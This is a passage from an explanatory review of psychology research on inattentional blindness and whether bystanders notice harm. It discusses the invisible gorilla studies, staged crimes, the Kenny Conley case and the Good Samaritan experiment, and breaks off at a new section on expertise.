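Later studies failed to find the effect. Stein, Grubb and colleagues (2017), in *No impact of affective person knowledge on visual awareness*, tested for it with binocular rivalry and with continuous flash suppression, in which a flickering pattern shown to one eye temporarily keeps the image in the other eye out of awareness. If gossip makes a face easier to see, the face should reach awareness sooner. Neither method showed an effect, and another group had found none the year before.

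Even the original result would be limited evidence about noticing, because an image can dominate for longer either by entering awareness more easily or by staying there once a person has seen it. Only easier entry would help someone notice a danger they had not yet seen, and researchers have found no effect of gossip on which face people see first.

The idea still has some support from experiments that show images in rapid streams. Eiserbeck and Abdel Rahman (2021) used the attentional blink to study how bad information about people affects awareness of their faces, and their earlier experiment (2020) did find an effect. The faces were second targets, however, so people were already trying to detect them. Social content can also dominate in binocular rivalry when people learn nothing about it beforehand. *Social Interactions Receive Priority to Conscious Perception* found that two actions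 were equally visible on their own, but not when one was part of an interaction between people. Unlike a history of lying, though, an interaction is visible in the picture.

Philosophers have used this research to explain how a good person notices things that others overlook, such as a train passenger struggling to stand with heavy shopping bags. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, propose that attention is sensitive to morally relevant features, such as a wince of pain, and that where attention goes affects moral judgement. Their evidence includes moral pop-out, the gossip experiment, and studies in which people considered moral dilemmas, were tempted to cheat or divided money. In one of the money experiments, people who had to decide quickly were more or less generous depending on whose payoff the experimenters made them look at first. The theory could still be right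 without pop-out or the gossip effect. But the dilemmas, temptations and payoffs were all part of the participants' task, so these experiments do not show that harm draws attention away from unrelated work. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, accepts that attention matters but argues that memory explains most of the findings. On this view, pop-out comes from semantic priming, and the gossip effect comes from a tendency to learn and remember bad things. What people notice then depends on which information comes to mind most easily, which is why someone who sincerely believes in equality can fail to notice their own discrimination. The failed replications are a problem for both accounts, since there may be no gossip effect to explain.

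### Whether people have to be looking for threats

When people are told to look for a certain kind of thing, it distracts them more easily, even in places where they know it does not matter. For instance, a person searching for angry faces is slower to ignore an angry face off to one side. In some earlier experiments, threatening pictures hardly distracted people who were not searching for threats. If that were generally true, a danger would not attract the attention of someone who had no reason to expect it.

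In everyday life, people often watch for danger while doing something else, as when someone looks for their car in an unfamiliar car park at night. Brown (2026) tested a version of this in five experiments with 119 people in total. Each trial went as follows:

1. A person memorised a picture of a spider or a kitten.
2. A group of letters appeared for a tenth of a second, and the person reported whether it contained an X or an N. In the first experiment, a picture of a spider, a kitten or a bird appeared to one side at the same time.
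3. The person saw another animal picture and judged whether it differed from the memorised one.

The picture beside the letters was irrelevant to the letter search, and it was never the memorised picture, so looking at it did not help with the memory test either. If people took longer to find the letter when the picture was a spider than when it was a bird, the spider had drawn their attention.

In the first three experiments, keeping a spider in mind did not make other spiders more distracting. Taken together, however, the experiments gave evidence that spiders drew attention whichever animal people had memorised.

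In the last two experiments, however, spiders distracted people more if they had memorised a spider. Kittens never had a similar effect. In the fourth experiment, the order of events was no longer predictable, so people had to be ready for the memory test at any moment. In the fifth, they could prepare their response to the test in advance.

The samples were small, so the first three experiments could have missed weaker effects of memory. With 22 usable participants, the first could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Brown explains the change by proposing that something held in mind guides attention only when a person gives it enough priority. If that is right, merely remembering an instruction to look out for danger may do little to help someone absorbed in another task notice danger. They might also need to be ready to act on the instruction.

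These results concern how quickly people found a letter, not whether they noticed an unexpected danger. Each person in the first experiment did 288 trials, a third of them with a spider beside the letters, so the spiders soon stopped being a surprise. Nor does a slightly slower response to the letters mean the person would have mentioned the spider.

### Threats that nobody expects

Inattentional blindness experiments more closely resemble running into danger while busy with something else. In *Spiders at the cocktail party*, Joshua New and Tamsin German (2015) gave people a task in the centre of a screen and then showed an unexpected drawing elsewhere on the screen. When the drawing was a spider, many people noticed it and could say where and what it was. They were much less likely to notice a hypodermic needle, a housefly or the spider's lines rearranged. New and German argued that human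 vision has kept a special sensitivity to spiders because they threatened our distant ancestors.

Brown, too, counts this result among the evidence that spiders attract attention when they are irrelevant to the task. But most of the harms that people need to notice today are more like the needle, and an inherited sensitivity to spiders would not help with them. A needle can injure someone, but people have to learn that it is dangerous, just as they have to learn what a forged signature or an unusual series of payments might mean.

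In *The unexpected killer* (2018), Vanessa Beanland and colleagues found a smaller advantage for threats. They showed 111 people both a threatening and a neutral unexpected object while tracking their eye movements. Nineteen percent noticed the threatening object and 11 percent noticed the neutral one. If threat had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3.5 percent of the time. People who were more anxious or in a worse mood were not significantly more likely to notice either object.

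The two results and the published odds ratio of 4 imply that twelve people noticed only the threat, three noticed only the neutral object and nine noticed both. The remaining 87, or 78%, noticed neither. The estimate of the threat's advantage is imprecise because it depends on the 15 people who noticed just one object. The high rate of blindness is much more certain, and it fits with a simulated traffic stop in which police trainees and officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

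## How attention to a task hides visible events

Psychologists have two standard ways of making people miss something in plain view. They can flash an unexpected object for a fraction of a second while people make a quick judgement about something else, or leave it in view for several seconds while people track moving objects. Many people miss the unexpected object with either method, and how many do depends heavily on the task.

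### A cross and a brief flash

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness", developed the brief method in the 1990s. Nartker and colleagues used it in their experiment, in which people judged which arm of a cross was longer and a red line appeared without warning on the fourth trial.

According to a summary in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), about 25% of people miss the object when they are looking at the cross and the object is slightly to one side. About 75% miss it when the cross is to one side and the object appears exactly where they are looking, so people can look directly at something without noticing it. Perhaps they move their attention to the cross with some effort and suppress whatever is in the place their attention has left.

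Many experiments then add two more trials:

| Trial | What people know | What they do | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Nothing about an extra object | Judge the cross | How many notice something they do not expect |
| Divided attention | Something else might appear | Judge the cross and watch for it | Whether they can see the object while doing the task |
| Full attention | Something else might appear | Ignore the cross and look for it | Whether they can see the object at all |

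If someone misses the object on the critical trial but reports it on the full-attention trial, the experimenter can rule out that their eyesight was poor or that the object was too faint or brief to see. If they also report it on the divided-attention trial, judging the cross cannot have used up all their attention. They probably missed it the first time because they had no reason to watch for it.

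Simons and Chabris describe the amount of inattentional blindness as the difference in noticing rates between the full-attention and critical trials. If 95% of people noticed an object when they were looking for it and 60% noticed it when they did not expect it, the amount would be 35 percentage points.

Some researchers discard anyone who misses the object on the full-attention trial. Nartker and colleagues left out both extra trials, partly because critics argue that discarding these people makes inattentional blindness look rarer than it is. After judging several crosses, a person may well keep attending to the cross even when told to ignore it, and so miss the object.

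### The gorilla

The longer method goes back to the 1970s, when Ulric Neisser superimposed films of two games and asked people to follow only one. In the first experiment, the players in a hand-slapping game stopped and shook hands. Only one of 24 people mentioned the handshake unprompted, and three more did when asked. In a later film, a woman with an open umbrella walked through a basketball game for about four seconds, and six of 28 people reported her. People who watched without a task always reported her.

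The superimposed figures were partly transparent, and many psychologists suspected that people missed things because the films looked odd. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, then at Harvard, therefore made some films with superimposed layers and others with a single camera and solid figures. In each film, two teams of three, one in white and one in black, passed basketballs for 75 seconds. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds.

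Each of 192 people watched one film and silently counted one team's passes. Half kept a single count, and the others counted bounce passes and passes through the air separately. Overall, 46% missed the unexpected event. The share was 58% for the transparent films and 33% for the ordinary ones, so transparency made people miss the event more often but was not the only cause.

The next table shows the percentage of people who *noticed* the event in the ordinary films, with 12 people behind each figure.

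| | Counting the white team | Counting the black team |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, one count | 42% | 83% |
| Gorilla, two counts | 50% | 58% |
| Umbrella woman, one count | 100% | 58% |
| Umbrella woman, two counts | 83% | 58% |

The well-known claim that half of people miss the gorilla comes from another version of the film, in which the gorilla stops among the players, faces the camera, thumps its chest and walks off after nine seconds. Only 12 people watched this version for the 1999 paper, and six missed the gorilla. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 21% to 79%. Adding the 24 people who counted the white team's passes in the ordinary gorilla film gives 19 misses out of 36, or 53%, so "about half" is a fair summary for people following the white team. Only seven of the 24 people who followed the black team missed the gorilla.

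The people who noticed the unexpected event were still doing the counting task. Simons and Chabris replaced anyone who lost count, and among the rest, noticing correlated only weakly with counting errors (0.15 on average).

### Three tests, and one valid trial per person

Researchers have since blamed inattentional blindness for many mistakes that may have other causes. Hults and colleagues propose that a study has to pass three tests before anyone can be sure it measures inattentional blindness:

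1. The object is wholly unexpected.
2. People can do their main task without detecting the object.
3. The researchers measure noticing directly, by asking people whether they saw the object or by recording an action that clearly shows they did.

Inattentional blindness means missing something visible that is unexpected and not part of the task. In one study, people counted how often a surgeon used an instrument, and many could not remember how many swabs were left at the site. This does not meet the first condition, because people expect swabs in an operation. A study that asks people to check an X-ray for a fracture and report anything else abnormal does not meet the second, because every abnormality is then part of the task.

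Each person provides only one valid trial, because people who expect something unusual will look for it. Hults and colleagues discuss an experiment that hid a gorilla in three of a series of X-rays. Anyone who spotted the first gorilla would have been looking for the next. In Neisser's early experiment, people who noticed one odd event were more likely to notice later ones. Asking "did you notice anything unusual?" has the same effect, because it tells people that something unusual might appear.

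Researchers need large groups because each person gives only a single yes or no. Estimating a miss rate of around 50% to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 people. Researchers also can't measure how often a particular person would miss unexpected events, as they could by testing a radiologist on 100 X-rays.

The strict results apply most directly to people who have no reason to suspect that something harmful is there. A clerk who has heard that the files sometimes contain threats is more like a participant in the divided-attention trial, even if the clerk's main job is still to sort the files.

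### Why people see what they are set to see

Across all the films, 58% of people counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Simons and Chabris attributed the difference to the gorilla being black, like the team the first group was watching. Both groups were about equally likely to notice the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours unlike either team's.

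Steven Most and colleagues tested the idea with shapes in *How not to be Seen* (2001). Black and white shapes moved around a screen, and people counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges. Then an extra shape crossed the screen. People tracking black shapes noticed a dark grey one more often than a light grey one, and people tracking white shapes did the opposite. The same shape was easier or harder to notice depending on the task, so its appearance alone could not explain whether people saw it.

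In another experiment, the extra object was a bright red cross. It differed from everything else in colour, shape, brightness and path, and stayed in view for five seconds. Nearly 30% of people missed it. They would have found it at once among the black and white shapes if they had been searching for it.

The attentional set can have a very large effect. In a similar task with black and white squares, Nartker and colleagues found that 29% of people missed an extra shape in the colour they were tracking, and 87% missed one in the colour they were ignoring.

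People can notice an unexpected shape because it resembles the shapes they are tracking or because it differs from the ones they are ignoring. In an experiment with only black and white shapes, an unexpected shape that matches the tracked ones also differs from the ignored ones, so the two causes can't be separated. *Similarity of an unexpected object to the attended and ignored objects* describes evidence that nearly all of the effect comes from how much the shape differs from the ignored ones. If so, people do the task partly by filtering out anything that looks like the shapes they should ignore, including an unexpected object.

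This could make harm harder to notice. A bookkeeper checking the totals in a ledger learns to skip the column of notes, and so could be especially likely to miss a threat written there. These experiments didn't test people reading ledgers, but Hults and colleagues similarly suggest that a radiologist searching an X-ray for something light may be more likely to notice an unexpected light spot than a dark one.

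People notice some unexpected things whatever the task. In Mack and Rock's experiments, people typically noticed their own name or a smiley face, though they tended to miss their name if one letter was wrong. Evidently, people can notice an unexpected thing because of its meaning. But one's own name is an extreme case, since few warning signs are as familiar, and people don't always notice even that. According to Noba's module, people who wear headphones and repeat the speech in one ear notice their name in the other about a third of the time.

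### How demanding the task is

A harder task usually makes people miss more. In the basketball films, 64% of people who kept one count noticed the unexpected event, compared with 45% of those who kept two. Most of the difference came from the transparent films, where 56% noticed it with one count and 27% with two. In the ordinary films, 71% and 62% noticed it, a gap that chance could easily explain.

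Counting two kinds of pass is harder because people have to look more closely to tell the passes apart (perceptual load) and remember two running totals (cognitive load). We can't tell from the films which of these mattered. Matias, Belletier and colleagues (2022), in *The role of perceptual and cognitive load on inattentional blindness*, combined studies that had varied one or the other. Inattentional blindness clearly increased with perceptual load, but the evidence on cognitive load was unclear. A cluttered page may therefore hinder noticing more than having a lot to remember, although few studies have tested both kinds of load together.

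Conversation can also keep people from noticing what is in view, even though it leaves their eyes free. Ira Hyman and colleagues found that people talking on a mobile phone while crossing a university campus were less likely than other pedestrians to notice a clown riding past on a unicycle.

People still miss visible events when the task is easier. Even in the ordinary films with a single count, 14 of 48 people missed the unexpected event. Outdoors, joggers counting how often a runner ahead touched their head have also run past a staged fight without noticing it.

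### Whether some people are better at noticing

*Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (Simons and colleagues, 2024) found little evidence that any measure of cognitive ability or personality predicted who would notice an unexpected object. The review identified 38 suitable research reports and could calculate effects from 31 of them, covering 74 separate groups of people, 14 measures of cognitive ability and 19 of personality. By contrast, tests of attention and memory do predict performance on many attention tasks in which people know what to look for, including the attentional blink.

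Being good at the main task doesn't seem to help people notice unexpected things either. In *The effects of individual differences and task difficulty on inattentional blindness*, Simons and Jensen (2009) gradually sped up moving objects until each person could track them with 75% accuracy. Some people could track objects more than twice as fast as others, but they were no more likely to notice something unexpected. People did miss the unexpected object more often when the tracked objects moved faster. Experience in the task also seems to help little. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object.

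Hults and colleagues conclude that noticing the unexpected might not be an ability at all. That is possible, but a weak correlation is also what one would expect from a measure as crude as a single yes or no. Frischkorn (2024), in *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities or personality*, introduces a plan by Simons's team to test 2,000 people, with three noticing tasks for each. One of the plan's reviewers, Ruben Arslan, pointed out that random error in both measures shrinks the correlation between them:

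observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is how closely two equivalent measurements of the same people agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Arslan took the team's expectations to imply a correlation of about 0.13 between two noticing tasks. If 0.13 is the reliability of one such task and a memory test has a reliability of 0.8, the square root of their product is about 0.32, so a true correlation of 0.5 between memory and noticing would appear as only 0.16. Researchers would need about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. For most measures in the 2024 review, the total number of people was small.

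The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a stable talent for noticing, but no existing test can identify people who have it. If the true correlation between two noticing tasks is only 0.13, noticing in one only weakly predicts noticing in the other. If half of people notice in each task, someone who noticed in the first would have a 56.5% chance of noticing in the second, compared with 43.5% for someone who missed.

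The difference between expected and unexpected targets matters to employers. Airport baggage screeners know what they are looking for, and the more conscientious ones miss fewer targets in search tasks, so employers might hire for conscientiousness. For things nobody expects, Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer with a different task, to which the same object might be relevant. Training could also help by turning some unexpected problems into ones people expect.

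### What people can tell about an object they deny seeing

In Nartker and colleagues' experiments, people who said they hadn't noticed anything still did better than chance on questions about the object. They beat chance by much less when the object had stayed in view for five seconds than when it had flashed briefly.

| Experiment | Question about the missed object | Correct answers (chance is 50%) |
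|---|---|---|
| Line, a fifth of a second | Which side? | 64% |
| Line, a fifth of a second | Red or blue? | 58.5% |
| Moving shape, five seconds | Circle or triangle? | about 54% |
| Moving shape, five seconds | Orange or green? | about 52% |
| Moving shape, five seconds | Which side? | about 51% |

The last three figures come from the largest experiment, in which 2,339 people said they had noticed nothing. With that many people, even 52% for colour is statistically distinguishable from guessing, but the result for side is not.

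A correct answer does not always mean that the person perceived the object at all. In an earlier version with black and white shapes, people who had tracked white squares tended to guess that the extra shape was black, and those who had tracked black squares tended to guess white. They may have reasoned that they would have noticed a shape in the colour they were tracking. The guess was usually right because people did mostly miss shapes in the other colour. Nartker and colleagues switched to orange and green to address this problem, and people's sensitivity to colour fell from a d′ of 0.82 to 0.12.

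One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, estimated how many people would still count as blind after allowing for lucky guesses, assuming that each person either knew the answer or guessed at random. In the largest experiment, Nartker and colleagues reported a miss rate of 29%, and the corrected rate was between 26% and 29%, depending on the question. For the brief red line, the same correction lowers the miss rate by about eight percentage points.

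The earlier correction for people's caution about saying "yes" lowers the miss rate much more, to about 16% in the largest experiment. The two corrections don't have to agree, because they measure different things. Some people may have vaguely sensed something extra crossing the screen without being able to tell its colour or shape. They would say "yes" if they were less cautious but would still do badly on the follow-up questions. The assumption of two equally wide bell curves could also explain part of the difference.

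The results on confidence are odd. The 204 people who were most confident that they had noticed nothing chose the correct side about 60% of the time. The 601 who were only fairly confident did so about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. If faint awareness made people less sure of their "no", the most confident group should have done worst. Perhaps some of them clicked the top of the scale carelessly. Their score was still significantly above chance after a correction for testing several groups, but this result is the weakest part of an otherwise strong set of experiments.

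### Unseen, forgotten or unreported

Psychologists disagree about what happens in a person who says "no". The standard view is that the person never consciously sees the object, although the brain may still process it. In *Implicit Processing During Inattentional Blindness*, Nobre, de Melo and colleagues combined experiments in which missed objects seemed to affect people's responses. But journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, and when members of the same group corrected for this in 2022, the effect disappeared. Nartker and colleagues add that when a missed object does influence someone, the person may have been dimly aware of it.

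Robert Becklen and Daniel Cervone used the umbrella film to test the "inattentional amnesia" account, which holds that people see the object but forget it. The woman was reported by 35% of people when the whole film played and by 33% when it stopped just after she had left. If people had seen her and then forgotten, fewer should have reported her after the longer delay. When the film stopped with her still halfway across the court, only 7% reported her, though people could describe where the players were. Defenders of the forgetting account would have to say that people forget the object almost as soon as they see it. Nartker and colleagues accept that some forgetting may occur, but it can't be complete if people can still answer questions about the object.

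The remaining explanation is that people see something and don't report it. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who had not mentioned the event at the first question did so later. This suggests that the others had nothing to report, though Nartker and colleagues suspect that people don't like to contradict their earlier answers. Their comparison with people who were shown no extra object is better evidence that viewers are cautious about reporting one. However, people who notice the umbrella woman sometimes smile or laugh, and those who report nothing don't, which is hard to explain if they saw her clearly and kept quiet.

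Nartker and colleagues favour the explanation that people have a degraded awareness of the unexpected object. This fits the results from brief flashes well but the results from five-second displays less well, because most of the people who denied noticing the moving shape could tell almost nothing about it. None of the evidence suggests that many people clearly see the unexpected object and then deny seeing it.

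Even if people do retain a trace of what they miss, it might be of little use for noticing harm. Brain recordings suggest that people who miss an object still process some of its visual structure, such as where a figure ends and the background begins. But when researchers showed people words they were not attending to, their brains responded no differently than to meaningless strings of letters. Someone could therefore retain a faint impression of a line of text without understanding that it was a threat.

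## Whether bystanders notice assault, theft and people in need

Even when they are busy, people might be better at noticing a beating, a theft or a sick stranger than something harmless, such as a person in a gorilla suit. Psychologists have tested this with staged and filmed crimes, partly because a Boston police officer said he had run past a beating without seeing it.

### Kenny Conley and the beating at the fence

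In the early hours of 25 January 1995, Boston police chased four murder suspects by car into a dead-end street. Michael Cox, a plainclothes officer, ran after one of them, Robert Brown, and grabbed at him as he climbed a fence. Other officers mistook Cox for a suspect and beat him unconscious. Kenneth Conley, an officer who had arrived in another police car, climbed the fence after Brown and caught him about a mile away.

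Two years later, Conley told a federal grand jury that he had seen nobody beating Cox, and nobody between himself and Brown. Prosecutors charged him with perjury on both points and with obstructing justice. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Conley v. United States* (First Circuit, 2003), the jury acquitted him of lying about the beating, but convicted him of obstructing justice and of lying when he said he had seen no one else chase Brown to the fence. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study suggests police officer wrongfully convicted for missing the 'obvious'* gives the more usual version, that the jury convicted him for denying that he saw the beating.

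The judge sentenced Conley to just under three years in prison, but he had served none of it by 2003. In *Conley v. United States* (2005), the First Circuit agreed that the conviction could not stand, because prosecutors had withheld an FBI memo that cast doubt on a key witness's memory.

Conley could well have missed a fight to one side while he was intent on a suspect ahead of him. His denial that he saw Cox, another officer, running between him and the suspect is harder to believe, although he argued that Cox might have been behind him by then.

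The key witness, Officer Richard Walker, had joined the chase and also said that he had not seen the beating. He first told investigators that he saw an officer behind Cox, then took it back. He told the grand jury that he had felt guilty about not seeing more of what was "right in front of me", and had begun "conjuring up pictures" of what he should have seen. If that is true, he reported something he had not seen because he believed he should have noticed the harm. The court also considered the possibility that Walker had changed his story to protect Cox, who was his friend.

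### Joggers and a staged fight

Simons and Chabris opened their book *The Invisible Gorilla* with Conley's case. But Simons (2011) admitted in *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight* that nobody had tested inattentional blindness under conditions like those Conley faced, so Chabris and his students Adam Weinberger and Matthew Fontaine staged a fight on a college campus.

Each person jogged for three minutes about 30 feet behind an experimenter and counted how often he touched his head. About a minute into the run, they passed two students punching and kicking a third, according to WYSO's *Why Seeing the Unexpected Is Often Not Believing* (2011). The fight was about 8 metres from the path, and the students also yelled and coughed.

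Seven of 20 people (35%) noticed the fight at night, and nine of 16 (56%) noticed it in daylight. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers also varied the counting task in daylight. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) reports that 72% of participants noticed the fight when they had nothing to count, and 42% when they had to count touches of the left and right hand separately. This is better evidence that attention matters, because both groups ran past the same fight in the same light. Even with nothing to count, more than a quarter of the people following the runner missed the three-person fight.

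Conley's task was harder than the joggers'. He was chasing a murder suspect in the dark, probably watching for a gun, and had to climb a fence. But other differences make his account less plausible than theirs. The officers beat Cox at the fence where Brown climbed over, while the joggers stayed at least several metres from the fight. Unlike the joggers, Conley also had some reason to expect violence, because he was chasing a suspect in a shooting. The joggers answered questions soon after their run, but Conley testified two years after the chase, so he could have seen something and forgotten it.

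Simons accepts that the experiment cannot establish what Conley saw. It does show that a person can run past a fight without noticing it, which supports Conley on the charge the jury acquitted him of. The jury convicted him for claiming that he saw nobody else chasing the same man, and the experiment does not test that claim.

### Crimes on film

*Crime Blindness*, a review by Hyman, Wulff and Thomas (2018), defines crime blindness as people's failure to see a crime or accident directly in front of them. Most of the evidence comes from people watching videos in which actors commit a crime. The table includes the experiments in that review and an assault study from 2022.

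| Crime in the film | What viewers were doing | Viewers who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a bag in a shopping centre | Only watching | 90% |
| | Counting shopping bags | 38% |
| | Counting blue shirts | 19% |
| Theft of a backpack in a hallway | Watching for a theft | Almost all |
| | Only watching | About two thirds |
| | Counting white shirts | Under 25% |
| Kidnapping at a bus stop, girl led away by the hand | Watching for a bus | 35% |
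| Kidnapping at a bus stop, girl fights and screams | Watching for a bus | 46% |
| Physical assault | An absorbing task | 34.5% |

The viewers' task strongly affected whether they noticed the crime. In the shopping centre film, people counting bags noticed a bag theft twice as often as people counting shirts, as one would expect if their attentional set included bags. The seriousness of the crime seems to have mattered less. A screaming child raised noticing by only 11 percentage points, and over half the viewers still missed the kidnapping.

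Some viewers who "missed" the quieter kidnapping may have seen it without recognizing it as a kidnapping. An older woman sits down next to a girl, takes her hand and leaves with her, so a viewer might take them for relatives. The researchers also filmed a harmless version, in which the woman only sits and talks. Asking viewers of that version whether they noticed the woman at all would help separate people who did not see her from people who saw nothing wrong.

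*Inattentional blindness in eyewitnesses to crime* (Cullen, 2020) tested more directly whether greater danger makes a crime easier to notice. Cullen filmed an assault with and without a weapon, and the weapon made no difference to how many people missed the assault. This is some evidence against danger attracting attention, but a weapon in someone's hand is small, and viewers may have had to notice the fight before they could notice the weapon.

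A detailed answer about a crime is poor evidence that the witness noticed it at the time, because people who miss a crime may still describe it later. In *Does Experiencing Inattentional Blindness for Crime Influence Eyewitness Recall?* (2022), the source of the assault figure in the table, 174 people watched the film. Those who missed the assault were more likely to repeat false details that the researchers had given them afterwards, and some said they had answered certain questions using only what they had been told. Cullen, Crittenden and Tobin (2025), in *Witnesses who experience inattentional blindness are only less accurate and confident*, found that asking witnesses to describe events in their own words limits the problem. Among their 206 viewers, those who had missed the assault were less accurate than the others when they answered specific questions, but not when they described the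 film in their own words.

Almost all viewers of the hallway film who were told to look for a crime noticed the theft. They were better than other viewers at picking the thief out of a line-up, but also more likely to accuse an innocent man who had been standing in the hallway. Those who accused him had seen the theft but misidentified the thief.

### Looking for hazards on the road

People can fail to report a pedestrian even when they are looking for danger, as drivers are supposed to. Kristen Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs of roads taken from inside a car, for 1.5 seconds each, and asked whether the road was safe to drive on. In one photograph, 10% of people did not report a child running towards the road. More than half did not report an adult or child standing close to the road.

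The running child may have been easier to notice for reasons other than the danger it was in. People judging whether it is safe would look for a child running towards the road, rather than for someone standing on the verge. A running figure may also stand out more because of its posture. By the criteria of Hults and colleagues, the child was part of the main task, so missing it was not inattentional blindness in the strict sense. The 10% is closer to a miss rate for people who are looking for harm but have very little time.

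### A stolen idea

Some wrongs look like ordinary behaviour unless the bystander remembers what happened earlier. In *Social inattentional blindness to idea stealing in meetings*, Masters-Waage, Kinias and colleagues (2024) put 154 people in a virtual-reality meeting with four actors. One actor suggested a riverside location, and about 90 seconds later another repeated the suggestion as his own. Nearly everyone later chose it as the best idea. Only 30% correctly named the actor who had suggested it first, not reliably more than the 25% expected from guessing, and 39% wrongly credited the actor who had repeated it.

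The researchers call this "social inattentional blindness", but their question tested memory. Someone could notice that the second man was repeating an idea and then forget which of the others had said it, or name the right man without having noticed a theft. The researchers could estimate how much of the failure was poor memory for who said what by also asking who first suggested an idea that nobody stole. The script also left it unclear whether the second man meant to take the credit, so a person who noticed the repetition could reasonably have seen nothing wrong with it.

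### Hurried students and a man in a doorway

Noticing is the first step in Bibb Latané and John Darley's classic model of helping. The best-known finding, that people are less likely to help when others are present, mostly concerns later steps, such as taking responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) discusses residents who watched an attack from their windows and could see from the lights opposite that others were watching too. Each resident had noticed the attack but could leave it to someone else to act.

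Other people can also affect whether a bystander notices anything. Macmillan's *Concept Practice*, a textbook exercise, teaches that so much happens in a crowd that people notice less of what is happening to anyone in it. But a companion can help. In Hyman's study of the unicycling clown, 71% of people walking in pairs noticed the clown, compared with 51% of people walking alone and 25% of people on the phone. If each member of a pair had a 51% chance of noticing the clown and told the other, both would know about it 76% of the time, close to the observed 71%.

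In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied people who were alone when they passed someone in need. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and sent them to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

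The paper gives the results as percentages, and only one set of group sizes fits them.

| How hurried | Students | Offered help | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Go straight over | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The groups at either end are tiny, so the exact percentages mean little, but students in more of a hurry did help significantly less. Of the students whose talk was on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference was not significant, and with so few students, the true difference could lie anywhere from 6 points in the opposite direction to 54 points in favour of the parable. Psychologists often cite the result as proof that thinking about the Good Samaritan does not make people behave like him, but the study is too small to show that.

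It is less clear why the students who walked past did not help. The man in the doorway rated each student from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that the student had not noticed him as possibly in need, a 1 meant that the student had noticed this but offered no help, and higher scores meant more help. The published averages imply that between four and six of the nine late students who did not help scored 0.

A 0 could mean either that a student did not see the man or that the student saw him and did not think he needed help. The interviews afterwards suggest it was usually the second. Almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, so they must have seen him. Darley and Batson concluded that many had not worked this out as they passed. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. They had a reason besides indifference, because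 the experimenter they were helping was waiting for them.

The interviews are weaker evidence of what students thought in the alley. If a student did not bring up the man, the interviewer asked about him, which could have prompted the student to reinterpret what they had seen. It is also easier for a future minister to say they didn't realise the man was ill than to say they left him there. The paper does not report how many students gave each explanation.

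Behaviour also cannot settle whether a bystander noticed someone in need. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped right over the man in the doorway, but that does not prove they knew he was there. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, cite a study in which pedestrians avoided an obstacle in their path without realising they had done so. Asking each student, a few steps past the doorway, what they had just seen would give much better evidence of whether they had noticed him.

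### The missing harmless event

In these studies, people busy with something else often missed assaults, thefts and a kidnapping. Moral seriousness therefore does not reliably make people notice an event. It might still make them slightly more likely to notice, but most of these studies lacked the comparison needed to test this, between each crime and an equally conspicuous event that harms nobody.

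Comparing results from different studies does not solve the problem. In daylight, 56% of joggers noticed the staged fight, while 42% of people who kept one count of the white team's passes noticed the gorilla. But the fight was noisy, unlike the gorilla, and the joggers were outdoors doing a different task. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Some experiments do include a harmless control. Wulff and Thomas collect several in their review, and the results are inconsistent.

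| Harmful thing | Noticed | Harmless thing | Noticed | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman leaving a suspicious package | 50% | Woman dressed as a pirate | 19% | Yes |
| Threatening objects such as a gun, easier task | 60% | Objects such as a flower | 35% | Yes |
| Threatening objects such as a gun, harder task | 35% | Objects such as a flower | 19% | No |
| Spider | 52% | Flower | 58% | No |
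| Drawings of threatening objects | 50% | Drawings of other objects | 39% | No |
| Pictures of threatening objects | 32% | Pictures of other objects | 53% | Yes, in the opposite direction |

The first row comes closest to a real crime. Its figures are for people with no experience of security work who watched security-camera footage and described what happened. They noticed the woman with the suspicious package more than twice as often as the pirate costume, though the costume is surely odder. The task may explain this difference better than the danger does, because people watching security footage are supposed to look for suspicious packages. The reversed result in the last row came largely from two objects that people seldom identified, a sword and a snake. In that experiment, people noticed animals more often than inanimate objects, whether or not they were dangerous.

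None of these controls separates moral wrong from danger. A picture of a gun or a spider shows a threat, but nobody in it is doing anything wrong. A better version of the jogging experiment would randomly assign people to pass either a fight or three friends play-wrestling, with the same movements, noise and distance from the path. The experimenters would first ask whether the joggers had seen anyone beside the path, and then what those people were doing. If violence raised noticing from 50% to 65%, the experiment would need about 170 joggers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A filmed version would be much easier to run but would lose the realism of the original.

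## What experience changes in spotting danger

Most of the people in these experiments had no training in spotting crimes or emergencies. Police officers, radiologists and lifeguards look for danger as part of their work, and some have done so for decades. Their experience could affect what they notice in two opposite ways.

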